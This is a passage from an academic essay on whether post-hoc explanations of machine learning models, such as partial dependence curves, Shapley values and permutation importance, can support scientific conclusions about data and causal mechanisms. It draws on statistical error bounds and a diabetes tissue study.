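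Oh and Jin add that a scientist whose model had the right structure would believe something true, but only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported a false belief if the scientist had been given the other model.

This argument is sound for claims about inner workings but too strong for counterfactual claims about inputs and outputs. Both formulas imply that flipping either switch changes the light, and it does. If a model gives the right output for every setting a person could choose, a faithful explanation of its input–output behaviour also correctly describes the effects of changing those settings, whatever happens inside the model. Oh and Jin could reply that someone must first show that the model remains right when people *set* the inputs instead of observing them. Past records usually cannot show this, so the scientist still needs an experiment or a causal assumption.

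Building causal knowledge into the model does not remove that need. A researcher might design a network that can reach a diagnosis only through recognised signs of disease. A faithful explanation would then mention those signs, but only because the researcher had already decided they mattered. Oh and Jin also point out that such a constraint does not determine the finer steps, so the network could still detect each sign by a process unlike anything in the body.

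### Explanations as useful distortions

Another defence starts from the fact that scientists learn from models that are partly false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they did not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. The law makes this clear by leaving them out.

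Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. On the view of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result in question. The five-kilometre limit did not meet this standard, because the distance nitrogen travelled made a large difference to how much of the pollution was attributed to each source.

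The same test suits post-hoc explanations better than a demand for perfect fidelity. A surrogate that matches its model on 85% of cases might be a good simplification or a misleading one, depending on the other 15%. Sullivan reports that Fleisher defended feature-importance methods such as LIME on these grounds in 2022, arguing that they simplify the model, pick out the features that make a difference and focus on one causal pattern. Sullivan, however, finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail the test.

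Both mainly discuss how well an explanation represents the *model*. Sullivan separates this from how well the model represents the world. So if Fleisher's argument succeeds, it supports the second premise of the original argument but does not make the conclusion follow.

Sullivan's earlier work, as Oh (2024) summarises it in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, holds that scientists can learn from a model without knowing how it works inside. The greater obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. With little such evidence, scientists can use a model to suggest how something might happen, but they need evidence about the real causes before they can conclude that it does happen that way. This is close to Oh and Jin's position, since that evidence has to come from outside the model.

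### Explanations as estimates of the data

Statisticians answer more directly. They choose a property of the data-generating process, show that an explanation method would calculate it exactly if the model were perfect, and then work out how large the method's error could be for a real model.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the idea with Portuguese students' grades, marked from 0 to 20. A linear regression predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with the average grade in Portuguese, 12.55, and adds 0.77 for each further point in Portuguese. The slope can be interpreted directly as the strength of an association, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that used all the available student data reduced the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights can be interpreted this way. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore interpret the network's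 behaviour as a whole instead of its individual parts.

A *partial dependence curve* shows a model's average prediction at each value of a chosen feature S. The conditional version, PD_f(x_S), averages over cases that share the value x_S, so it traces the conditional v(S) from the Shapley calculation across the feature's whole range. If f is the best predictor, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], the curve gives the average outcome among the cases at each value. It is then a fact about the data, even though the calculation used only the model's predictions.

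If the model is imperfect, its error limits the error in the curve:

E[ (PD_f(X_S) − PD_m(X_S))² ] ≤ E[ (f(X) − m(X))² ].

The right-hand side is the model's avoidable error. The inequality holds because averaging predictions can cancel some of their errors but cannot increase their mean square. Unlike the earlier limit on interventional Shapley values, this limit does not require independent features.

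The table compares this curve with the interventional version for the lender's model, f = 0.9x₂, and for the best predictor, m = x₁. The lender's model has an avoidable error of 0.19.

| Curve | Lender's model | Best predictor | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, conditional | 0.81x₁ | x₁ | 0.036 |
| Postcode, conditional | 0.9x₂ | 0.9x₂ | 0 |
| Debt, interventional | 0 | x₁ | 1 |
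| Postcode, interventional | 0.9x₂ | 0 | 0.81 |

The conditional curves describe average losses almost correctly, even though the lender's model uses the wrong feature. However, they do not show causal effects. The true effects are 1 for debt and 0 for postcode, but the conditional curve for postcode has a slope of 0.9 even for the best predictor. The best predictor's interventional curves match the true effects, but those of the lender's model are completely wrong.

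Watson cites Zhao and Hastie's result on when an interventional curve has a causal meaning. The other features must account for every common cause of the chosen feature and the outcome, and must not include anything that the chosen feature affects. In practice, as the lender's example shows, the model must also be right about combinations of features that rarely appear in the records.

### How certain the estimates are

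Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, use a dataset of 918 heart patients to show why a curve also needs a measure of uncertainty. They compared three models by the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of heart disease and the recorded diagnosis, coded as 0 or 1. A random forest had the lowest error (0.125), followed by logistic regression (0.130) and a single decision tree (0.258). They trained the forest on 60% of the records and calculated its conditional curve for age. The predicted probability of disease rose with age, with a small bump around 55.

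The bump could be a feature of the disease or an accident of the records that went into training. If training is repeated on different samples from the same process, the expected squared error of the curve at any age is

bias² + variance.

Suppose half of all 55-year-olds have the disease, and the estimates from forests trained on different samples average 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 0.06² + 0.03² = 0.0045. Molnar and colleagues estimate the variance by refitting the model on resampled data. They also correct for overlap between the training samples, which would otherwise make the estimates look more certain than they are.

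Refitting does not reveal bias. In this example, averaging hundreds of forests would give a precise but wrong estimate of 0.56. The conditional curve for a single feature is simple to check because it estimates an average outcome. An analyst can compare it with the share of held-out patients of each age who have the disease. But the method is less impressive for the same reason, since the analyst could have estimated an average outcome without a complicated model.

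The model is more useful for questions about what a feature adds to the others. *Conditional permutation importance* is the rise in a model's error when a feature's values are replaced by random draws that fit the other features. For the best predictor of loan losses, it is 0.38 for debt and 0 for postcode, correctly, since postcode adds nothing once debt is known. For the lender's model, it is 0 for both. The 0 for postcode is right about the data, even though postcode is the only feature this model uses. The 0 for debt is right about the model, which ignores debt, but wrong about the data, where debt helps predict losses.

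A partial dependence curve with a confidence interval can therefore support a conclusion about the data under these assumptions:

- The records are independent draws from the population that the conclusion is about. The COVID-19 networks failed at new hospitals because the original images did not represent them.
- Training used a measure of error that is lowest when the model predicts the average outcome, such as squared error. Minimising absolute error would lead the model towards the median instead.
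- The model is close to the best predictor, and repeated training does not produce the same mistake each time.
- The analyst has estimated the distribution of the other features well. In the heart example, this required further models and an assumption about how the continuous features vary.

None of these assumptions is causal, and neither is the conclusion.

### From association to mechanism

Oh's main example in defence of post-hoc explanations is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue in type 2 diabetes. They trained models on images of tissue stained to show different kinds of cell, then used attributions and related methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The explanations highlighted the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas, and the tissue around them. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from islets to nearby fat cells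 and found that it was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

Oh presents this as scientific knowledge produced by post-hoc explanation. The association is well supported, but the evidence for it comes from measuring the tissue. The measured distances do not depend on what the model computed, so the association would still be supported even if the explanations had misdescribed the model. The explanations suggested what to measure, which is valuable when an image contains thousands of possible features.

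Klein and colleagues' best model also relied more on other islet cells and on nerve tissue than on beta cells, which make insulin and have long been central to theories of diabetes. Oh takes this as a challenge to those theories. This finding is weak evidence against them, because the model was trained to tell patients from healthy people, and changes caused by the disease can be as useful for that as its causes, or more useful.

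Oh and Jin's later paper allows this use of explanations to find hypotheses, on one condition. A feature that a model relies on might be an artefact like the laterality markers, so it counts as a serious candidate only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be put to a real test. That seems right, though a candidate can need less support when it is easy to test. Measuring a distance in stored tissue takes little work, so a lab could reasonably check many poor candidates to find one good one.

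When its assumptions hold, the statistical reply lets a researcher go beyond a hypothesis and state that a feature predicts an outcome in a population, by how much and with what uncertainty. But a faithful explanation of an accurate model does not always support such a claim. In the breakfast example, a faithful attribution for an accurate diabetes model gives weight to what a patient ate, even though that is unrelated to having diabetes. The researcher therefore has to choose a method that estimates the association in question.

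Oh and Jin are right that the original argument fails for causal mechanisms. Klein and colleagues' finding led to the hypothesis that fat cells impair nearby islets through chemical signals. The shorter distances fit that hypothesis, but they would also fit a disease that separately damages islets and increases fat in the pancreas. More accurate models and more faithful explanations of the same images would not distinguish between these possibilities, but an experiment that blocked the signals without otherwise changing the tissue could.
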